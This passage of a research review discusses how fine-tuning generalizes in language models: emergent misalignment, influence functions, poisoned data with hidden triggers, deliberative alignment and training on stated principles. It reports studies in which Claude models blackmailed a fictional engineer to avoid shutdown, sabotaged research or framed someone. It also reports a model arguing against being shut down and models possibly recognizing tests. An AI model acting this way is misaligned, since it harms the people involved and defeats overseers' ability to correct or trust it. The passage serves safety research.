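They did not test emergent misalignment, but their account fits some of its features. The requests in the insecure-code set look like ordinary work for an assistant, so training on them should affect the default persona. The educational requests set up a more unusual situation, and in GPT-4.1 the misalignment appeared mainly in similar situations.

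### One trait or several

A single malicious trait should increase different kinds of misbehavior together. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* with a benchmark that measures eight kinds separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. When testing each model, they left out items on the subject of its training data. They also used matched harmless data as a control for 12 of the datasets.

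Some kinds of misbehavior were already common before fine-tuning and had less room to increase. Domingues and colleagues therefore measured each change as a share of the possible increase:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If deception rises from 60 to 70 percent, for instance, the shift is 0.10 / 0.40, or 0.25.

The usual misalignment rate, based on the eight questions from the original study, correlated at 0.84 with the average shift across all the behaviors. This suggests that the behaviors share something that varies in strength. But models with the same overall rate often misbehaved in different ways. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, the median difference on the behavior where each pair differed most was 0.28, while random variation in the test items would produce only about 0.07.

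Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero on the original questions, yet discrimination shifted by 0.18. Measuring only one rate can therefore miss other changes in behavior. These results are consistent with the finding that three Gemma features caused different kinds of misalignment, and they suggest that training strengthens a mixture of traits.

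The models also differed greatly in how susceptible they were. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B but only 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Both figures are hard to interpret, because Ministral had become less capable, which may have lowered some of its scores, and the fine-tuning method changed only part of Qwen's unusual architecture. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

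### Which bad examples matter

If training strengthens a general trait, every bad example might contribute about equally. Paulo and colleagues tested this with influence functions. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, then removed 20 percent of the examples and trained the model again. The table gives approximate results for each way of choosing which examples to remove.

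| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random 20 percent | 45% |
| Most influential 20 percent | 40% |
| Least influential 20 percent | 55% |

Some examples clearly contributed more than others, but no small group accounted for the whole effect. Training on 5 percent of the data, about 295 examples, gave misalignment rates between 20 and 60 percent, depending on the examples. Some of this difference may arise because certain examples teach the narrow task better. A model trained on only the least influential fifth also gave less bad career advice.

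The influence scores are some evidence of a general trait. Scores based on one type of test question, such as everyday advice, worked reasonably well for other types, such as questions about the model's worldview. If each training example affected only the questions most similar to it, the scores should have transferred poorly.

However, the examples that mattered most differed between models. For car advice, the rankings from most pairs of models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and education advice, some correlations were negative. Two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Paulo and colleagues also had a language model rate the examples for qualities such as wrongness, subtlety and overconfidence, but these ratings only partly explained the influence scores. A reviewer therefore cannot tell how much an example will contribute just by judging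 how bad it looks.

Reddy and colleagues measured how closely the gradient of each of the original 6,000 insecure examples and their 6,000 secure counterparts matched the gradients of harmful answers from a misaligned model. Compared with the 50 percent expected by chance, a randomly chosen insecure example matched more closely than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5 percent of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4 percent of the time in a Qwen model.

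This links the code to harmful answers that look nothing like it, as an explanation based on a shared trait would predict. But the signal in Qwen is too weak to identify individual bad examples reliably. The method also used answers from models that were already misaligned, so this experiment does not show that a developer could have used it to predict the misalignment before training.

### Inspecting examples one by one

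Reddy and colleagues also used gradients to filter data before training, but their goal was to make models harder to attack, not to prevent emergent misalignment. They started with Tulu 3, a popular public fine-tuning set of 939,343 examples, and removed the 20 percent whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. Attacks on a Qwen model trained on the rest succeeded 37 percent of the time, compared with 47.7 percent after training on the full set. When a language model instead chose what to remove by reading each example for unsafe content, attacks still succeeded 47.3 percent of the time.

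A developer who reads every training example can still miss much of what makes the training set unsafe. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Developers therefore need to test the trained model even after approving every example.

Some risks also depend on how examples combine. In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues reported that adding clean, contrasting data to poisoned data that has little effect by itself can make a model behave badly under a hidden condition. Inspecting examples separately would not reveal this, because the clean examples are harmless on their own and contribute only by contrasting with the poisoned ones. Removing suspicious examples one at a time could also be misleading if each has little effect without the others.

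Suppose the refund assistant's training records include cases in which clerks quietly underpaid customers who had bought plane tickets. Each record might look like an arithmetic mistake, and a reviewer would see the pattern only by comparing refunds for tickets with refunds for other purchases. If the company trained the assistant on these records anyway, it should test the assistant on questions unrelated to refunds, both with and without a mention of air travel. An assistant that passed only the questions that didn't mention air travel could still mislead someone who asked for advice about a trip.

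## Training on principles or on sample answers

In the insecure-code experiments, the same flawed answers had different effects depending on the reason for writing them. Developers might be able to use this by training a model on the principle behind samples of good conduct as well as on the samples themselves, so that it behaves well in situations no sample covers. Psychologists have found that examples still influence people who know the principle, and the same may be true of models.

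### People with a rule in front of them

In 1991, the psychologists Allen and Brooks gave volunteers a rule for sorting drawings of imaginary animals. Animals with at least two of three features (six legs, an angular body and spots) were "builders," and the rest were "diggers." The volunteers practiced on eight animals and then sorted eight new ones. Each new animal differed from an old one only in whether it had spots.

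Sometimes that changed the right answer. An animal with six legs, a round body and spots is a builder, but an almost identical animal without the spots is a digger. An animal with six legs and an angular body is a builder with or without spots. The rule gave the right answer for every animal, but the volunteers were slower or less accurate when a new animal resembled an old one from the other category.

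Thibaut and Gelaes (2006) point out in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule* that similarity may not have been the only cause. People who check the features in the order of the rule can stop after two if those two agree. They can never do this with the misleading animals, because changing the spots alters the category only when the other two features disagree. Also, animals with all three features or none are the easiest to sort, and these are never misleading. Thibaut and Gelaes corrected for both problems in an experiment with 24 students, who had the rule on paper throughout, and the effect disappeared. It returned in a second experiment, in which the new animals looked more like the old ones.

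Hahn, Prat-Sala and Pothos (2002), in *How Similarity Affects the Ease of Rule Application*, raised a different objection, that the builder rule is equivalent to a prototype and so may itself lead people to judge by similarity. They therefore gave 91 students rules that required one or three particular features, and varied only features that weren't part of the rule.

With the one-feature rule, resemblance to the training examples made no clear difference to how people handled items that fit the rule. With the three-feature rule, they wrongly rejected 4.6 percent of the fitting items that closely resembled a training example and 6.1 percent of those that did not. They were also faster on the similar items, by 110 milliseconds in the first test block and 37 milliseconds in the last.

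In a later experiment, from 2010, telling people whether each answer was right did not remove the effect. Brumby and Hahn tried to reproduce that result with a computer model that can either apply the rule or recall an example, and that more often uses whichever has worked better. With feedback, the model learned to avoid recalling examples, and its similarity effect shrank. The effect did not shrink in people, which suggests that they weren't choosing to consult the examples.

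Brooks and Hannah (2006), in *Instantiated Features and the Use of "Rules"*, found a similar effect for single features. A familiar-looking version of a feature influenced people more than an unfamiliar one that fit the rule equally well, even when they had the rules from the start.

These effects are small when the rule is clear, and smallest when it is simple. Principles of good conduct are neither clear nor simple, so we should expect examples to matter more for them.

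### One instruction or a hundred examples

A more basic question is whether an instruction in a language model's training data changes the model's behavior at all. The model could learn to repeat the instruction without ever following it.

*Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) studied this with short computer programs that had made-up names. One of them, "Blaankle," doubles a number and drops any minus sign. A model can learn it by training on the program's text, which serves as an instruction, or on worked examples, such as a problem in which Blaankle turns −3 into 6. In the test, the model must apply Blaankle to new numbers without seeing the program.

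The researchers trained the models in two stages because the models first needed practice in connecting programs with what they do. The first stage used 100 programs, each with its text and 30 worked examples. The second stage used only the text of 100 other programs. Afterward, Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, gave the right result 37 percent of the time for programs it had seen no worked examples of. Either stage alone gave low accuracy.

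Cook and colleagues then compared training on a program's text with training on worked examples of it, using models that had all gone through the first stage. Training on the text worked about as well as, or better than, training on up to 100 examples. This comparison doesn't count the 3,000 worked examples used in the first stage. If examples worked equally well without that stage, a developer would have to teach about 30 new programs before training on text reduced the total number of examples needed.

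The method has other limits. Models carried out a program much more reliably when its text was in the prompt. They also learned better from code than from the same procedure in ordinary English, although the gap was smaller in larger models. Companies write their principles for models in ordinary English, which is far less precise than a program.

An experiment with ciphers shows most clearly what an instruction can add. Researchers invented three ciphers and trained GPT-4o on examples that mostly used a few common shifts, such as 13. The model did worse on less common shifts, as expected if it relied on similar examples. When it was trained on the ciphers' code instead, its accuracy depended much less on the shift. Training on both worked best, because the code corrected the bias in the examples and the examples gave the model practice.

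### Training on a written policy

Safety training can fail on requests phrased differently from its examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes these failures partly to models usually having to infer the rules from examples. In earlier methods, people or other models used a written policy to judge sample answers, but the model being trained saw only the judgments.

Deliberative alignment trains the model on the policy's content as well. The researchers start with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. They put the relevant part of the policy in its prompt and have it reason about a request before answering. Then they delete the policy from the prompt and train the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. To reproduce that reasoning, the model has to learn the policy. A final stage of reinforcement learning uses a grader that has access to the policy.

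Deleting the policy from the prompt during training may be important. *Watch and Learn* (2026) describes models that learned to work out a rule from example images in their prompts. Training raised their scores by 17.0 and 22.0 points in two comparisons when the prompts did not state the rule, but by only 12.1 and 12.3 points when they did. Models given the rule relied less on the examples. A model trained with the policy always in its prompt might likewise learn to rely on that text and do worse without it.

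OpenAI reported that o1, trained this way, resisted attempts to get around its safety rules better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and that the training generalized well to unfamiliar situations. But unlike those models, o1 could also reason at length before answering, so the comparison doesn't show how much the policy contributed.

In one published example, a user asks how to make payments that the police cannot trace, writing in a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. The model decodes the message, reasons that the policy forbids helping people break the law, and refuses. The encoded message looks nothing like an ordinary request, so the refusal cannot come directly from matching its wording to requests seen in training. The decoded request, however, may closely resemble one of them.

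The method also depends on the model that writes the reasoning. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studies weaker student models that learn from a stronger teacher model's reasoning about safety. It reports that larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training requests, so a student with a small teacher learns from worse samples.

### Refusals, reasons and advice

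In tests Anthropic designed, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares, in more detail than the earlier work, several kinds of training data meant to prevent this. The table gives approximate rates of misconduct for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

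| Additional training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| The model resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More data with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| The model advises people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The first two kinds of data show the same good conduct in situations much like the tests. The data with reasoning worked far better, and the difference remained when the researchers used 8,000 conversations of each kind.

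The best answers may have been more honest and deferential as well as better explained, because the researchers had produced them by telling the model to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training.

In the advice data, a person faces the temptation and the model only talks to them, whereas in the tests the model faces the temptation itself and can use software tools to act on it. The advice data still worked as well as the data modeled on the tests, with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens. If the model generalized by overall resemblance to its training examples, the advice data should have helped less. It also produced the lowest overall rate of misaligned behavior on a broader automated assessment.

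The researchers wrote the advice data using Claude's constitution, a document that describes the character and values Anthropic wants the model to have. In the last step, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in its prompt. Without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19 percent instead of 1 percent. The first drafts already followed instructions to respect the constitution, so those general instructions were evidently not enough to produce the lower rate.

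They also trained models on invented documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave admirably. None of the stories targeted the situations in the tests. The combination reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. One advantage of stories is that they can describe a character's reasons as well as its actions.

A model could memorize the constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues found that the models with more accurate recall of it also blackmailed less, and they take this as evidence that the models had partly internalized it. But more training of this kind could improve recall and reduce blackmail even if recall did nothing to prevent blackmail. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. Even Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, showed this gap, so the training seems to have partly taught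 knowledge about a character called Claude.

Two other results suggest that the models were still sensitive to features that should not matter. Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although a principle against sabotage should apply under any name. In a separate experiment, the researchers added descriptions of software tools to chat-based safety training. Misconduct in the tests fell faster, even though the tools were useless for the tasks and the users' requests stayed the same. The new system prompts were also more varied, which may explain some of the improvement. If the tool descriptions explain all of it, the improvement came partly from making the training look more like the tests.

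### What a stated reason does

Anthropic's comparisons don't show how a stated reason changes a model's behavior. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) studied this in a much simpler case in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They trained Qwen3-4B to box its final answers to math questions, and tested whether it would also box answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas. Some training answers began with the words "I always put my final answer in," followed by the command for drawing a box.

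| Sentence added to the training answers | Boxed answers to non-math questions |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| The statement about boxing | 94.5% |

The statement made the model generalize far beyond math, possibly because the model learns to write the statement and then continues in a way that agrees with it. The model was more likely to use a box when the researchers began its answer with the statement. When they trained it to write everything except the boxed answer, it still boxed 97.4 percent of its answers to the non-math questions.

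On this explanation, training stores a rule in the weights, and the model writes out the rule in its context before following it. Deliberative alignment may work in much the same way when a model recites a policy in its reasoning. Researchers could edit the recited text to test whether it helps cause the behavior, as Hahn and Chater's standard requires.

In the second row of the table, a sentence unrelated to boxes produced 62 percent of the improvement that the statement did. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this, and other irrelevant sentences they tried had smaller effects. Any experiment that compares answers with and without reasons may therefore credit the reasons with an effect that other added text could also have had.

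Their other experiments used a better control. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on advice that took animal suffering into account, and another on similar recommendations justified by ordinary practical reasons. On 200 new prompts, the first copy's answers showed more concern for animals than the second copy's. The first copy didn't bring up animals when asked about programming or scientific facts, so it had not just learned to mention them everywhere.

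Training on reasons can also strengthen unwanted behavior. A model trained on explicit reasons for its own continued operation argued against being shut down more strongly than one trained on practical arguments for keeping it running.

It is less clear how long the effect lasts. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived later reinforcement learning, though that learning used only tasks aimed at making the model harmless. De la Fuente and Conmy studied a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which had learned to behave better from answers based on a written philosophy. They found that later fine-tuning on harmless data could erase the good behavior while leaving the model's abilities intact. The behavior lasted better if the original training had included some of the model's own answers to ordinary requests.

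### Which other values change

Training a model to follow one value may also change how it treats others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured this for values from Anthropic's constitution in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. For each of 49 values, they trained four open models on sample answers that favored that value. They then tested each trained model on 66 values, using scenarios in which two values conflict.

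We might expect training on one value to help most with values that mean nearly the same thing. But the similarity of two values' written descriptions hardly predicted the effect of one on the other, with a correlation of 0.05. A better predictor was how similarly the model represented the two values internally when it acted on them, which had a correlation of 0.45. (Any measure that treats the two values symmetrically could reach only about 0.89, because training on honesty, say, might affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty.)

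The result shows that a developer cannot predict the side effects of training a model on a value by reading the value's description. Because these models learned from sample answers, the result doesn't show how training on a stated principle would generalize.

The same internal measure also helped predict how firmly a model would hold to its values. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a reply that violated those values into each model's conversations, as if the model had written it. Models returned to their values more reliably when they represented the six values similarly, with a correlation of 0.43. The similarity of the values' descriptions had no clear effect.

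### Telling a principle from a nearby example

A model that does well on an unfamiliar test may have learned a principle. It may also have seen similar cases in training, or recognized that someone was testing it.

Recognition is the hardest of these to rule out. Anthropic's researchers used models whose original training ended before the company published the blackmail scenario, so that training could not have included descriptions of it. The models might still have recognized the scenario as artificial. Training on millions of tokens of similar temptations could make this more likely by teaching a model what such tests look like. The advice data should carry less of this risk because it contains no scenarios in which the model itself faces a temptation.

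A more direct control would be to train two copies of a model on opposite claims about which situations are tests, as Højmark and colleagues do, and compare them in the same scenario. If only the copy that believes it is being tested behaves well, the good result does not reflect a principle.

Researchers can test whether the stated reason matters by keeping the sample answers the same and changing only the reason. In the first set of refund records, every request that went to a supervisor was both large and about electronics. A company could train one copy of its assistant on these records with the explanation that large payments need a second check, and another with the explanation that electronics are often involved in fraud. A third copy would get an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

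The company would then ask each copy for a $5,000 refund on a plane ticket and a $20 refund on headphones. If the first copy sends only the ticket request to a supervisor and the second sends only the headphone request, the reasons determined how the copies generalized. If all three behave alike, the reasons made no difference.

Anthropic's advice data looks very different from the tests, but in both, someone could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. A model could still match situations by this shared theme without applying a principle, much as the largest model studied by Grosse and colleagues drew on passages with related themes.

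A stricter test could be modeled on Allen and Brooks's misleading animals. Suppose the training data includes an employee who wants to skip a safety review to meet a deadline, and the assistant advises against it. The test case has the same employee, deadline and review, but the review board has already approved the work and the employee only wants to avoid filing the same form twice. An assistant that relies on resemblance to the training example will object again, while one that understands why reviews matter will see no problem.

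Some of these altered cases will be harder than the originals for reasons unrelated to resemblance, as Thibaut and Gelaes found with the animals. Researchers would also need to give the same altered cases to a copy of the model that never trained on the originals. If that copy makes fewer mistakes, the remembered cases are the likely cause of the difference.
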